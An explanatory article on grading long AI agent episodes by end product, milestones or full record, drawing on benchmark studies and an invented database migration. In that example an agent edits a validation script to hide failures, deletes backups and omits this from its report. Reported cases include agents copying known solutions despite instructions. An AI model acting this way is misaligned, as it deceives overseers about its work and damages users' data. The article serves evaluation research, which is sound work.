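# Grading long AI agent episodes by end product, by sampled parts or by the whole record

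## Three ways to grade a long agent episode

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a web browser, a command line or a database connection. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it stops. An *episode* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the stop. Episodes range from a few actions to thousands, and the long ones last for hours. A grader then decides whether the work is fit to use, counts as a success in a test, or should be rewarded in training. The grader can look at what the agent delivered, check some of its steps, or read everything it did.

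### What an episode leaves behind

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write an episode as a sequence

τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, a_T, s_T),

where a_t is the agent's action at time t, such as a click or a typed phrase, and s_t is the screenshot that follows it. An action together with what the agent observed in return is a *step*. The size of a step varies from system to system. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) an action is one complete response by the model, which may hold a page of reasoning as well as a call to a tool, so 400 steps can mean an afternoon's reading or a week's.

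The *whole record* is the complete log of an episode's steps, which engineers also call its trajectory, transcript or trace. Researchers from the British and American government institutes for AI testing and several other bodies list the usual contents in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). A log usually holds the input instructions, the model's replies and tool calls, the tools' output, and metadata such as time stamps and error codes. Depending on the model and setup, it may also hold the model's written reasoning. A log covers only what the logging software captured. For example, a command that deletes a folder often returns no text, so the log may hold one short line for the command and no record of what the folder contained.

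The *end product* is what the agent hands over when it stops, such as a code change, a report or an edited file. The *final state* is wider. It is the condition of all the files, databases and outside systems the agent could touch, once it has stopped. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has made a booking, but the real test is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. (Anthropic calls the final state the "outcome", a word Rosset and colleagues use for the verdict on whether the user's goal was met.) Nobody can inspect all of a final state. A grader checks the places that come to mind, and she can't notice that something is missing unless she knows what was there before.

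A *segment* is a run of consecutive steps from the whole record. A *milestone* is an intermediate result, specified in advance, that a grader can check as reached or not reached. Milestones can also divide the record into segments, as in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026). An agent that reaches K milestones leaves K + 1 segments, the last of which runs from the final milestone to the stop. This method assumes that, given the state at a milestone, what happens afterwards hardly depends on the steps before it. For example, once a household robot has picked up a cup, it matters little how it found the cup. The assumption is reasonable for predicting whether the agent will finish, but much less safe for grading, because an agent may reach a milestone by a route that its user would have forbidden, and a passed check establishes only the property that was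 tested.

The grader may be a human expert, a program that runs fixed tests, or a *model judge*, which is a language model that reads the material and returns a verdict. Experts and model judges often work from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that they mark one by one. The criteria often carry weights, and the score is then the points earned divided by the points available.

### Done, and done acceptably

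A grade can measure whether the agent did the task or whether it did the task acceptably. Descript, whose agent edits video, tests for both. According to Anthropic, Descript's criteria are that the agent doesn't break things, does what the user asked, and does it well. Only the second criterion tests whether the agent did the task.

The answers can differ in either direction. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that finds the right product in an online shop but cannot get past a login wall because it has no password. They give it full marks for execution, since it made no avoidable mistake, and none for the result, since the user has nothing. In the opposite case, an agent buys the product but adds a warranty that nobody requested. Rosset and colleagues count this as a failed outcome too, reasoning that a reasonable user would not forgive it. Another grader might prefer to say that the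 agent completed the task but behaved unacceptably. Both graders would reject the episode, which matters more than the label, but only if they know about the warranty.

The second question is hard to answer for long episodes because a result can look correct despite two kinds of fault. A *shortcut* is a way of passing the check without doing the work the check was meant to measure. *Unreported damage* is harm that the agent does during the episode and leaves out of its closing report.

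### An invented example

In an invented example, a company tells an agent to migrate its customer database to a new system. The agent takes 400 steps, and the company's engineers have set 8 milestones, one of which is a validation run without errors. The validation script compares each migrated record with the original. When some records fail partway through, the agent edits the script in 3 adjacent steps so that it skips them, and the next run reports no errors. In 1 later step, the agent deletes a backup folder, and its closing report does not mention the deletion. The finished database passes its checks, and the agent has reached all 8 milestones. Of the 400 steps, 60 write, delete or send something, including the 4 faulty ones.

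In this example, an expert needs 30 minutes to inspect the end product, 5 minutes to check a milestone and 1 minute to read a step.

The expert spends her half hour with the end product running the checks, trying some queries and reading the closing report, and she finds nothing wrong. The new database contains the bad records, and she would find them if she wrote a script to compare it with the old one, but nothing in the product gives her a reason to. The product also contains no hint of the backups. If she extended her inspection to the final state, she could compare the validation script with its original version and see the edit, and she could compare lists of folders from before and after the episode. But she would have to think of looking, and somebody would have to have kept the original script and the earlier list.

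Checking the milestones takes 40 minutes. If the agent had stalled, the expert could have learned from them roughly where it stalled and how much of the work she could keep. Here they are misleading because the validation milestone depends on the script that the agent altered. No milestone covers the backups, because nobody foresaw that the agent would touch them.

Reading the whole record takes 400 minutes, and it is the only one of these methods certain to show the expert all 4 steps. She still has to recognise them. A line that deletes a folder of backups is fairly conspicuous on its own, but she also needs the closing report to know that the agent didn't mention the deletion. The edits to the script are harder to recognise because they are small, are mixed in with many legitimate changes to other files, and look wrong only to a reader who remembers what the script was for.

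The expert could also make a *spot check*, reviewing steps or segments drawn at random with known probabilities. At a minute per step, 40 of the 400 steps would take her 40 minutes, but a random sample of that size would miss all 4 faulty steps about two times in three. If someone could reliably pick out the 60 steps that write, delete or send, she could read them all in an hour.

### False passes and false fails

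An expert who accepts this migration after inspecting the product has made a *false pass*, which means grading an episode acceptable when a full expert investigation would reject it. A *false fail* means grading an episode unacceptable when a full investigation would accept it. The *catch rate* is the share of faulty episodes that a grading method detects or, where the text says so, the share of faulty steps. The *base rate* is the share of all episodes that are faulty. The counts below, also invented, show how these quantities relate for 1,000 episodes.

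| | Investigation would reject | Investigation would accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader rejects | 70 | 45 (false fails) | 115 |
| Grader accepts | 30 (false passes) | 855 | 885 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10 per cent. The catch rate is 70 in 100, or 70 per cent, and the grader wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 good episodes, or 5 per cent. Somebody who has to act on a grade usually wants a different number, the chance that an accepted episode is faulty after all. In the table it is 30 in 885, about 3.4 per cent. With b for the base rate, c for the catch rate and f for the share of good episodes that the grader rejects, the general formula is

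b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

It depends heavily on b. If 40 per cent of the episodes were faulty, the same grader would accept 120 faulty episodes and 570 good ones, so more than one acceptance in six would be wrong. If only 2 per cent were faulty, fewer than one acceptance in a hundred would be wrong, but 49 of the 63 rejections would be of good episodes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) sets out the same arithmetic for a cancer test and calls the catch rate "sensitivity". Its terms for the errors are best avoided here, because a "positive" in medicine is a detected disease, which makes a missed fault a false negative. Rosset and colleagues use "positive" for a success, so they call the same error a false positive.

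Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity as a stable property of a test but warn that in practice it can shift with the population. For agents, the warning deserves more weight than the rule, because the sensitivity of an end-product inspection depends on which faults the agents commit. The inspection may catch nearly every episode with a missing file but almost none with a deleted backup.

### The expert's time and the expert's verdict

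Computers can run tests and store logs in bulk, and model judges can read far more than people can, but the supply of experts can't be expanded at will. The other graders depend on experts, because somebody has to check whether a model judge's verdicts are any good. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a single exercise that produced 6,390 episodes of cybersecurity work. Many of the records exceed 10,000 words, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human verdicts on model judges' verdicts, needed about 20 minutes per episode for customer-service tasks and 30 for data-analysis code, even with errors already flagged by a model judge. At 20 minutes each, 6,390 episodes would take 2,130 hours, more than a year of one person's work. Harder material takes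 longer, and for *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, the review stages alone took 3.15 hours per recorded task.

The methods that look less demanding also take up experts' time. Experts who compared finished pieces of professional work for *GDPval* (2025) took over an hour per comparison on average, more than twice the half hour assumed for the migration. Milestones and rubrics shift the work to before the episode. Each rubric in *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can replicate AI research, took many tens of hours to produce and involved an author of the original research paper. That much preparation makes sense when many agents will attempt the same task, but much less so for a database migration that happens once.

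Even after all this time, an expert's verdict can be wrong. In the *GDPval* comparisons, experts agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested expert judgement more directly in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It gave maintainers of open-source software 47 human-written code changes that their projects had accepted months or years before, without saying who had written them. The maintainers accepted about 68 per cent. Part of the gap may come from the setting, since they worked without their usual automatic tests. They also rated most of the changes as nearly ready, so the disagreement was mainly about the last bit of work. Experts also overlook things. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the reasoning of an automatic grader, the annotators reversed 16.6 per cent of their verdicts on whether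 a task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Some annotators may have deferred to the grader, but Rosset and colleagues attribute the reversals to failures that the annotators had missed.

An unreliable reference distorts every measurement based on it. Suppose the grader is now perfect on the same 1,000 episodes, but the expert who checks it misses 20 of the 100 faulty episodes and wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 good ones. The expert rejects 125 episodes, and the perfect grader rejects only 80 of these, so its measured catch rate is 64 per cent. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes the same downward bias in medicine, where both the new test and the reference may depend on fallible expert readings. It recommends that several experts read the same cases so that researchers can estimate the unreliability and correct for it.

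The bias can also be upward. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, warn that an imperfect reference may make a test look better or worse than it is. The correction methods they compared broke down when the test and the reference tended to err on the same cases. Such shared errors can easily occur when grading agents. Two experts who each spend half an hour on the migrated database would probably both accept it, and a model judge that also accepted it would be marked correct.

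## The case for judging the end product

The expert who inspected the migrated database missed two faults and accepted it. Much agent testing still relies on such inspections, mainly because users want the result. A company that orders a migration wants its data intact in the new system. It does not care in what order the agent copied the tables, or whether the agent tried a conversion at step 90 that failed and replaced it at step 95. A grader who marked the agent down for step 90 would be penalising a mistake the agent had already fixed.

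### Many routes to the same result

Anthropic concludes in its January 2026 guide that it is "often better to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Test designers are often tempted to check that an agent took particular steps, such as certain tool calls in a certain order. Anthropic found such checks too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers had not foreseen.

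Two good solutions to the same task can use very different methods. One small programming task in METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text and treats each emoji as one character, even if the computer stores it as several. The human programmer's version counts characters until it reaches the end of the piece. The agent's version first lists every boundary between characters and then looks up the two it needs. The agent's code is wordier, but it passes the human programmer's 26 test cases, and METR judged the two versions functionally identical. A grader who expected the agent to use the human's method would have wrongly failed it.

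Anthropic also describes a flight-booking problem from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The evaluation as written counted this as a failure, although Anthropic thinks the customer got a better solution. The example is good evidence that agents find unforeseen solutions, but it doesn't support product checks in particular, because a check that allows only one final booking will reject a better booking, just as a check that allows only one sequence of steps will reject a better sequence. The verdict also depends on whether the result is judged for the customer or for the airline, which might call the loophole a shortcut if it wrote its policy to prevent such bookings.

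The guide itself contains exceptions to this advice. Anthropic's sample grader for a support agent that handles refunds requires both that the refund was processed and that the agent called the tool for verifying the customer's identity. A refund to the right person looks the same in the database whether or not the agent verified their identity, so only the record can show that the agent skipped the required check.

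Programs that check the product are also fast, cheap and reproducible, which matters because agents behave differently from one attempt to the next. An agent that succeeds at a task three times in four will succeed three times running only about 42 per cent of the time (0.75³), so anyone who needs consistent behaviour has to run many episodes to test for it. Once a check is written, applying it to 100 attempts takes little more than computing time, whereas an expert would need about 670 hours to read 100 records as long as the migration's. The same check can also grade later models, so the scores are comparable.

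### Hidden unit tests

A *unit test* is a short program that runs a piece of code on a known input and checks the result. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python software, uses hidden unit tests to grade solutions. Each problem began as a real complaint about the software. A programmer fixed the problem in a *pull request* (a proposed change to a project's code) and added tests for the new behaviour.

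The benchmark gives the agent the old code and the complaint but not the new tests. When the agent stops, a program applies its *patch*, the set of lines it changed, and runs two groups of tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calls these Fail-to-Pass and Pass-to-Pass. The Fail-to-Pass tests failed on the old code and should now pass. The Pass-to-Pass tests passed before and should still pass, which guards against a patch that solves the problem by breaking something else. Hiding the new tests makes it much harder for an agent to write code that handles only the tested inputs.

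A correct patch must pass these tests, but a patch that passes may still be wrong, as *SWE-ABS* (2026) points out. The tests may not run all the code that the patch affects, or may check only superficial behaviour. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) measured part of the problem. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human programmer modified, although the projects contain many others. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 7.8 per cent of the patches that had passed turned out to be wrong, which lowered the agents' success rates by 4.5 percentage points on average. One patch to a data-encoding routine passed the selected tests but failed a test of the matching decoder.

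### Comparing the final state with a target

If an agent's job is to change records, a script can look up the relevant records when the agent stops and compare them with the values they should have. For the flight-booking agent, the relevant record is the reservation in the airline's database. WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, checks that an order exists in the shop's records, not just that a confirmation page appeared. OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a whole computer, uses scripts to inspect files, application settings and databases. The designers start each episode from the same clean copy of the environment, since leftovers from earlier episodes can help or hinder the agent. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the saved history of earlier attempts.

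The designers have to decide how much of the state to compare. Anthropic's refund example checks only two values, the status of the support ticket and the status of the refund, so an agent that also closed another customer's ticket would pass. Comparing every row in the database would reveal that error, but the designers would then have to exclude values that legitimately vary, such as timestamps, and allow for every acceptable way of completing the task. If they missed any, the check could fail an agent that did the task correctly. Neither check can detect damage in a system that the script doesn't examine.

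Scores can be badly distorted when a grader fails correct work. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95 per cent after the researchers fixed these errors and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, which may account for part of the increase. In another case, the instructions for some tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader required agents to exceed it, so models lost marks for following the instructions.

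The guide's advice on transcripts follows from errors like these. Anthropic says that designers can't know whether their graders work unless they read the records and grades of many attempts, and it doesn't take a score at face value until somebody has read some of the records. When an attempt fails, the record shows whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. Programs still grade most episodes by their products, and people read some of the records to check the programs. This probably catches false fails better than false passes, because a surprisingly low score gives designers a reason to read the records, while they may mistake a score that is too high for progress.

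### Expert review of the deliverable

Experts can judge qualities that are hard to test with a script, such as whether other programmers will understand the code. METR's March 2026 study of patches (code changes) written for SWE-bench Verified is a careful example. METR placed each patch in a private copy of the project as it stood when the problem was still open. A maintainer of the project reviewed the patch on GitHub, the website where programmers usually review such changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. The maintainer accepted the patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close the patch was to being acceptable.

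A maintainer who has just seen an elegant solution to a problem may judge the next attempt at it harshly. METR spread attempts at the same problem over separate rounds, tested whether the round affected the maintainer's decision, and found no sign that it did.

### Code that passes the tests but nobody can use yet

In August 2025, METR measured how much a reviewer can find in a product after the tests have finished. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and 4 hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed all the tests the maintainers had written in 38 per cent of runs (±19 percentage points).

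METR then reviewed one submission for each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be merged into the project's code without substantial further work. It estimated that the repairs would take 42 minutes on average. For the 4 submissions that had passed the tests, it estimated 26 minutes, about a third of the time a human had taken to do the whole task.

| Fault found by the reviewers | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
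|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests supplied with the code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor-quality code | 64% | 50% |

The right-hand column covers only 4 submissions, so the percentages are very rough. But apart from faults in the core function, faults were about as common in submissions that passed the tests as in those that failed, so the tests gave the reviewers little information about these other faults. Both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, and a company that wanted a quick internal tool might have accepted some of this code. METR, not the maintainers, estimated the repair times.

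The reviewers could see all these faults in the product. But the projects are public, and in several runs the agent had found the human programmer's solution on GitHub, although it had been instructed not to look at any code beyond the version it received. METR excluded those runs, checked the agent's other runs on the same tasks, and found and excluded a few more. A copied solution would probably have passed the tests and satisfied a reviewer too.

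### What maintainers would accept

In METR's larger study of March 2026, four maintainers from three projects themselves reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems. For its main comparison, METR used only patches that had passed the hidden tests and assumed that the maintainers would have rejected those that failed.

The same maintainers had accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34 per cent acceptance therefore received an adjusted score of 50 per cent. On this scale, success rates were on average 24.2 percentage points higher when judged by the tests than when judged by the maintainers. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

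Maintainers rejected some patches for style, but others because they broke other code or failed to solve the problem. Small flaws don't explain the gap either. When METR counted as a success every patch that maintainers rated more than 80 per cent of the way to acceptable, the adjusted scores were still only about half the test scores. The gap also affects claims about how long a task agents can handle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of success on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. METR is confident that the difference is large but less sure of the exact figures, because the benchmark's tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths.

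The adjusted gap is less certain than a figure like 24.2 suggests. The 68 per cent acceptance rate for human patches comes from only 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way, which METR's error margins don't include. The adjusted and unadjusted gaps together imply that, on average, about 58 per cent of attempts passed the tests and maintainers would have accepted about 23 per cent. On those figures, the adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true rate for human patches were 55 per cent, and about 30 points if it were 81 per cent. Some maintainers may also have recognised patches that their projects had already merged, which would make the human rate too high and the adjusted gap too wide.

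There is little evidence for the assumption about patches that failed the tests. Maintainers reviewed 31 such patches for 27 problems and found one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution, but METR had not chosen the patches at random. If the tests reject good patches more often than that, the real gap is smaller. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

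The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and its maker has since released several stronger ones. METR warns that newer models might give different results, and it doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. Better instructions might have removed many of the faults. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually get comments and revise their work.

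In ordinary use, where people can ask for revisions, acceptance rates are much higher. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests that developers had made with the coding agent Claude Code. Maintainers merged 83.8 per cent of them, and 54.9 per cent of those were merged without further changes. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports a merge rate of 71.48 per cent for 33,596 pull requests from several agents. These rates don't contradict METR's, because they reflect people's work as well as the agent's. A developer may have chosen a task that suits the agent, discarded bad attempts and corrected the rest.

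### Checks that look further into the product

Maintainers judge the product when they accept a change, and they can accept one that doesn't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that agents had made to speed up software. Only 18 delivered the gain, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Twenty-eight of the changes came with tests, but in 17 cases the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the change had worked. The researchers also found that 14 of the 30 changes altered the software's behaviour in some way that the description didn't mention. They learned all this from the products, by timing the old and new versions and generating more tests.

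*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of a later repair were 1.62 times those for human work in the same projects. At the time of merging, the changes that later needed repair looked nearly the same as the others. This limits how much more careful reading can help a maintainer, and makes better tests more attractive.

The method in *SWE-ABS* builds such tests in two steps. It first identifies the code that a correct patch affects and generates tests that run it. It then produces plausible but wrong patches that pass all the existing tests, and writes new tests to reject them. The tests must still accept correct solutions that differ from the human-written one.

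*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks that tests more than behaviour. It comes from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped to write it and spent more than 40 hours on each task. They divided their criteria into blockers, any one of which would stop them merging a patch, and lesser points of quality. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. This would have exposed the 17 useless sets of tests among the speed improvements. Another check limits which files the agent may change and by how much. Where correct solutions might use different names or wording, a language model adapts the hidden tests to the agent's version, so fewer correct solutions fail.

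FrontierCode also includes criteria that no test of behaviour could cover. In one task the agent has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is correct today, but if somebody later redirects warnings, the first line will be separated from the rest. A reviewer can see this by reading the code. When Lu and colleagues published the benchmark in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, 34.3 per cent on the 100 hardest tasks. They also claim 81 per cent fewer grading errors than SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. The company measured this itself, and its announcement applies the figure to false passes alone in one place and to false passes and false fails together in another.

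### Faults that leave the product unchanged

Better product review can therefore remove many false passes. It can find wrong behaviour that the original tests missed, damage to neighbouring code, useless tests, missing documentation and unrequested changes in the delivered files. It can also remove false fails by accepting more than one correct answer.

Reviewing the product more carefully can't reveal a fault in how the agent obtained it. If one agent works out a patch and another copies the identical patch, anyone who sees only the patches must give them the same grade. The difference may not matter to a user who just wants working software, and looking up a known solution is often sensible. But it matters a great deal in a test of ability, or when the user has forbidden looking up solutions. FrontierCode ran into this problem, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revised version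 that gives zero to any run flagged for consulting a source that contained the solution, however good the patch. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that this kind of retrieval is common on SWE-Bench Pro too.

Designers who want to keep grading by the product can try to prevent agents from finding an existing solution. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses a version of the benchmark that hides the project's saved history until the agent has finished and blocks access to GitHub. If such barriers hold, a correct patch is again good evidence that the agent solved the problem. But designers have to anticipate every place where the solution might be available and block access to it.

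Barriers can also prevent damage outside the deliverable, but they are harder to set up in real work because the agent often needs the access that makes the damage possible. The company in the invented example could have locked its backup folder before the migration began, but not the customer database, which the agent had to read in full.

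## The case for partial credit at milestones

Most product checks are pass or fail, so an agent that works for three hours on an expense claim and gets one field wrong receives the same zero as one that never opened the form. Supporters of partial credit argue that this discards most of the information in a long episode. A developer comparing two models wants to know which got further, and someone finishing the job by hand wants to know where to start.

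The waste grows as tasks get harder. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 command-line tasks. In 30 of the tasks, the agent has to rebuild a scientific or engineering program from examples of its behaviour. On these, the models averaged 0.221 under pass/fail scoring and 0.653 when they could earn credit at six successive stages. No model solved 24 of the 77 tasks, so pass/fail grades can't rank the models on them, but on 15 of those 24 at least one model earned more than a fifth of the marks.

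*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ten "capture the flag" challenges, in which an agent breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer and retrieves a hidden text. In preliminary tests no agent obtained the final flag in any challenge, so pass/fail grading would have given every model zero. With credit for intermediate results, the best of ten models averaged 35 per cent.

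Partial credit can also show that a failure was close to success. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long web tasks with a limit of 100 steps. On the hard tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 met every criterion only 11 per cent of the time but earned 53 per cent of the marks on average. Doubling the limit on 76 of the hard tasks raised the share it completed from about 10 per cent to about 65 per cent, because it had mostly been running out of steps.

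### How a milestone rubric is built

A designer starts from the finished job and lists the results it must contain. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, has 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In the expense claim task, the agent must follow a written guide, find the right amount among several receipts, match it to e-mails and bank charges, and react to a new message that arrives partway through. Each step leaves a result that a program can check later, such as a value in a field or an attached document. The designers write one check for each result, and the tasks average 27.25 checks. Programs do most of the checking, but model judges account for 11.53 per cent of the total score, answering yes-or-no questions about things like the look of an edited image.

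The designers then test the rubric. Two people complete the task and check that the items cover the main work with sensible weights. Several strong agents also attempt it, because they may find unexpected solutions. XLANG Lab looks for checks that are too loose or too strict. If a task requires the shortest walking route but the check covers only the stops along the way, an agent can earn the marks with a driving route. A check that is too strict may reject a correct answer over harmless formatting.

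Designers can sometimes take the items from existing material, as Al-Kaswan and colleagues did with published solutions to the challenges. For *Odysseys*, a language model drafted the items along with the tasks, and one of the researchers verified each item. The benchmark's 200 tasks have 1,225 items in total, with 3 to 12 per task. Each item states a requirement and how to verify it. For example, one item in a task about the cost of leasing a car requires at least three advertisements for livable trailers under $10,000.

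### Checks at the end and checks along the way

A designer can test for a milestone in the final state or at some point during the episode. The two tests can give different results, because an agent may reach a milestone and later undo it.

*OSWORLD 2.0* checks only the final state, so the agent can obtain the results in any order but gets credit only for those still there when it stops. Al-Kaswan and colleagues instead award milestones from the record. A language model summarises the log, and a judge then decides whether the agent reached each milestone, so an agent that finds a password keeps the credit even if it later forgets it.

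Li and colleagues combine the two approaches by running their checks on the current state every 30 minutes. They found 65 episodes whose final score was more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles, where a bad move can ruin earlier work. A grader who saw only the end would not know that these agents had once been further ahead. Crediting every milestone reached would help diagnose the agent, but it would count work that no longer exists and so misrepresent what the user receives.

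A record can also suggest success when the saved file is wrong. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, asked people to rate agents' progress out of ten from logs alone. Episodes that had passed the official tests averaged 8.86, and those that had failed averaged 7.88. In one failed episode, the log supported all nine checklist items, but the official test rejected the saved file. It is safer to check the final state wherever a milestone leaves a trace there, and to rely on the record only for steps that leave none, such as the identity check before a refund.

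### Adding up the marks

Once a grader has marked the items, somebody has to decide how they combine. Let m_i be 1 if the agent reached milestone i and 0 if it didn't, and let w_i be the points for that milestone. The commonest rule is a *weighted sum*:

S = Σ w_i m_i / Σ w_i.

A rule with *prerequisites* gives points for a milestone only if the agent also reached the milestones on which it depends. *All-or-nothing* scoring gives 1 if every m_i is 1, and 0 otherwise. A *gate* sets the score to zero if the agent did something forbidden.

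Suppose two more agents attempt the invented database migration, and the company has divided 20 points among its 8 milestones.

| Milestone | Points | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data exported | 2 | reached | reached |
| Tables created in the new system | 2 | reached | reached |
| Customer records loaded | 4 | reached | reached |
| Payment records loaded | 4 | missed | reached |
| Validation run without errors | 4 | reached | missed |
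| Company's applications switched over | 2 | reached | missed |
| Staff permissions copied | 1 | reached | reached |
| Handover report written | 1 | reached | missed |

Agent A missed the payment records. Its validation run still reported no errors, because the script compares only migrated records with their originals and no payments had been migrated. Agent B loaded everything but ran out of time while fixing errors that the validation found. The original agent reached all 8 milestones after editing the validation script, and it deleted a backup folder.

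| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B | Original agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.80 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Weighted sum with prerequisites | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum with a gate for deleting backups | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0 |

Agent A beats agent B on the weighted sum. But if validation counts only when both sets of records are present, and switching over counts only after that validation, agent A loses another 6 points and falls behind. The company would probably prefer that ranking, since agent A has connected the company's applications to a database with no payments in it. The ranking depends just as much on the weights. If the company had given the payment records 8 points instead of 4, agent B would have led on the plain weighted sum too, by 0.71 to 0.67.

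Only the gate lowers the original agent's score, and it works only if someone forbade the deletion in advance and built a check to detect it. None of these rules would have caught the edited script. FrontierCode's blockers are gates of this kind, but some designers use milder ones. For example, Qin and colleagues can add the official test result to the checklist as another item, so an episode that meets nine items but fails the official test scores 9/10.

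Averaging over several tasks can also reverse a ranking. Imagine one agent that completes the first of two tasks and achieves nothing on the second, and another that earns 0.8 on both. The specialist has the higher completion rate, 50 per cent against none, but the lower average, 0.5 against 0.8. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *TheAgentCompany*, a benchmark set in a simulated software firm. Their score is

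S = ½ × (points earned / points available) + ½ × F,

where F is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An unfinished task can therefore never earn as much as half marks. With this formula the specialist scores 0.5 on average and the other agent 0.4. The choice of one half is a judgement about how much unfinished work is worth, and nothing in the formula shows that it is right for a particular user.

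*PaperBench*, the test of replicating AI research, arranges its criteria as a tree. The whole replication is at the top and divides into parts, which divide further until each end point, or leaf, is something a grader can mark as met or not met. The rubrics for its 20 research papers have 8,316 leaves in total. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, so a leaf's influence is the product of the weights along its branch. If one experiment is worth a fifth of the whole and a particular result is worth a quarter of that experiment, the result is worth a twentieth of the grade. The tree prevents a part from gaining weight just because it is broken into more pieces. In a flat list with equal weights, dividing one requirement into ten would multiply its influence by ten.

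### Finishing tasks and getting most of the way

*OSWORLD 2.0* reports both kinds of score for the same episodes. The agents below had up to 500 steps, and the top three could issue several actions in one step.

| Model | Tasks completed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
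| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% |

Partial credit helps most in the lower half of the table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 9 tasks and MiniMax M3 completed 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their partial scores, 41.5 and 22.3 per cent, show much more clearly which did more of the work. None of the models that XLANG Lab compared by task length completed any task that takes a person longer than 163 minutes, but they still earned partial credit on those tasks.

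Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 swap ranks depending on whether they are compared by partial score or by completion. The half-point difference in partial scores is too small to support a ranking, and the five-point difference in completion amounts to only five or six tasks. The figures fit XLANG Lab's conclusion that the Claude models are better at turning progress into finished tasks, but it would take more tasks or repeated runs to be sure. Having 27 checks per task doesn't make up for the small number of tasks, because the checks are not independent. An agent that misreads the guide at the start may fail a dozen of them for the same reason.

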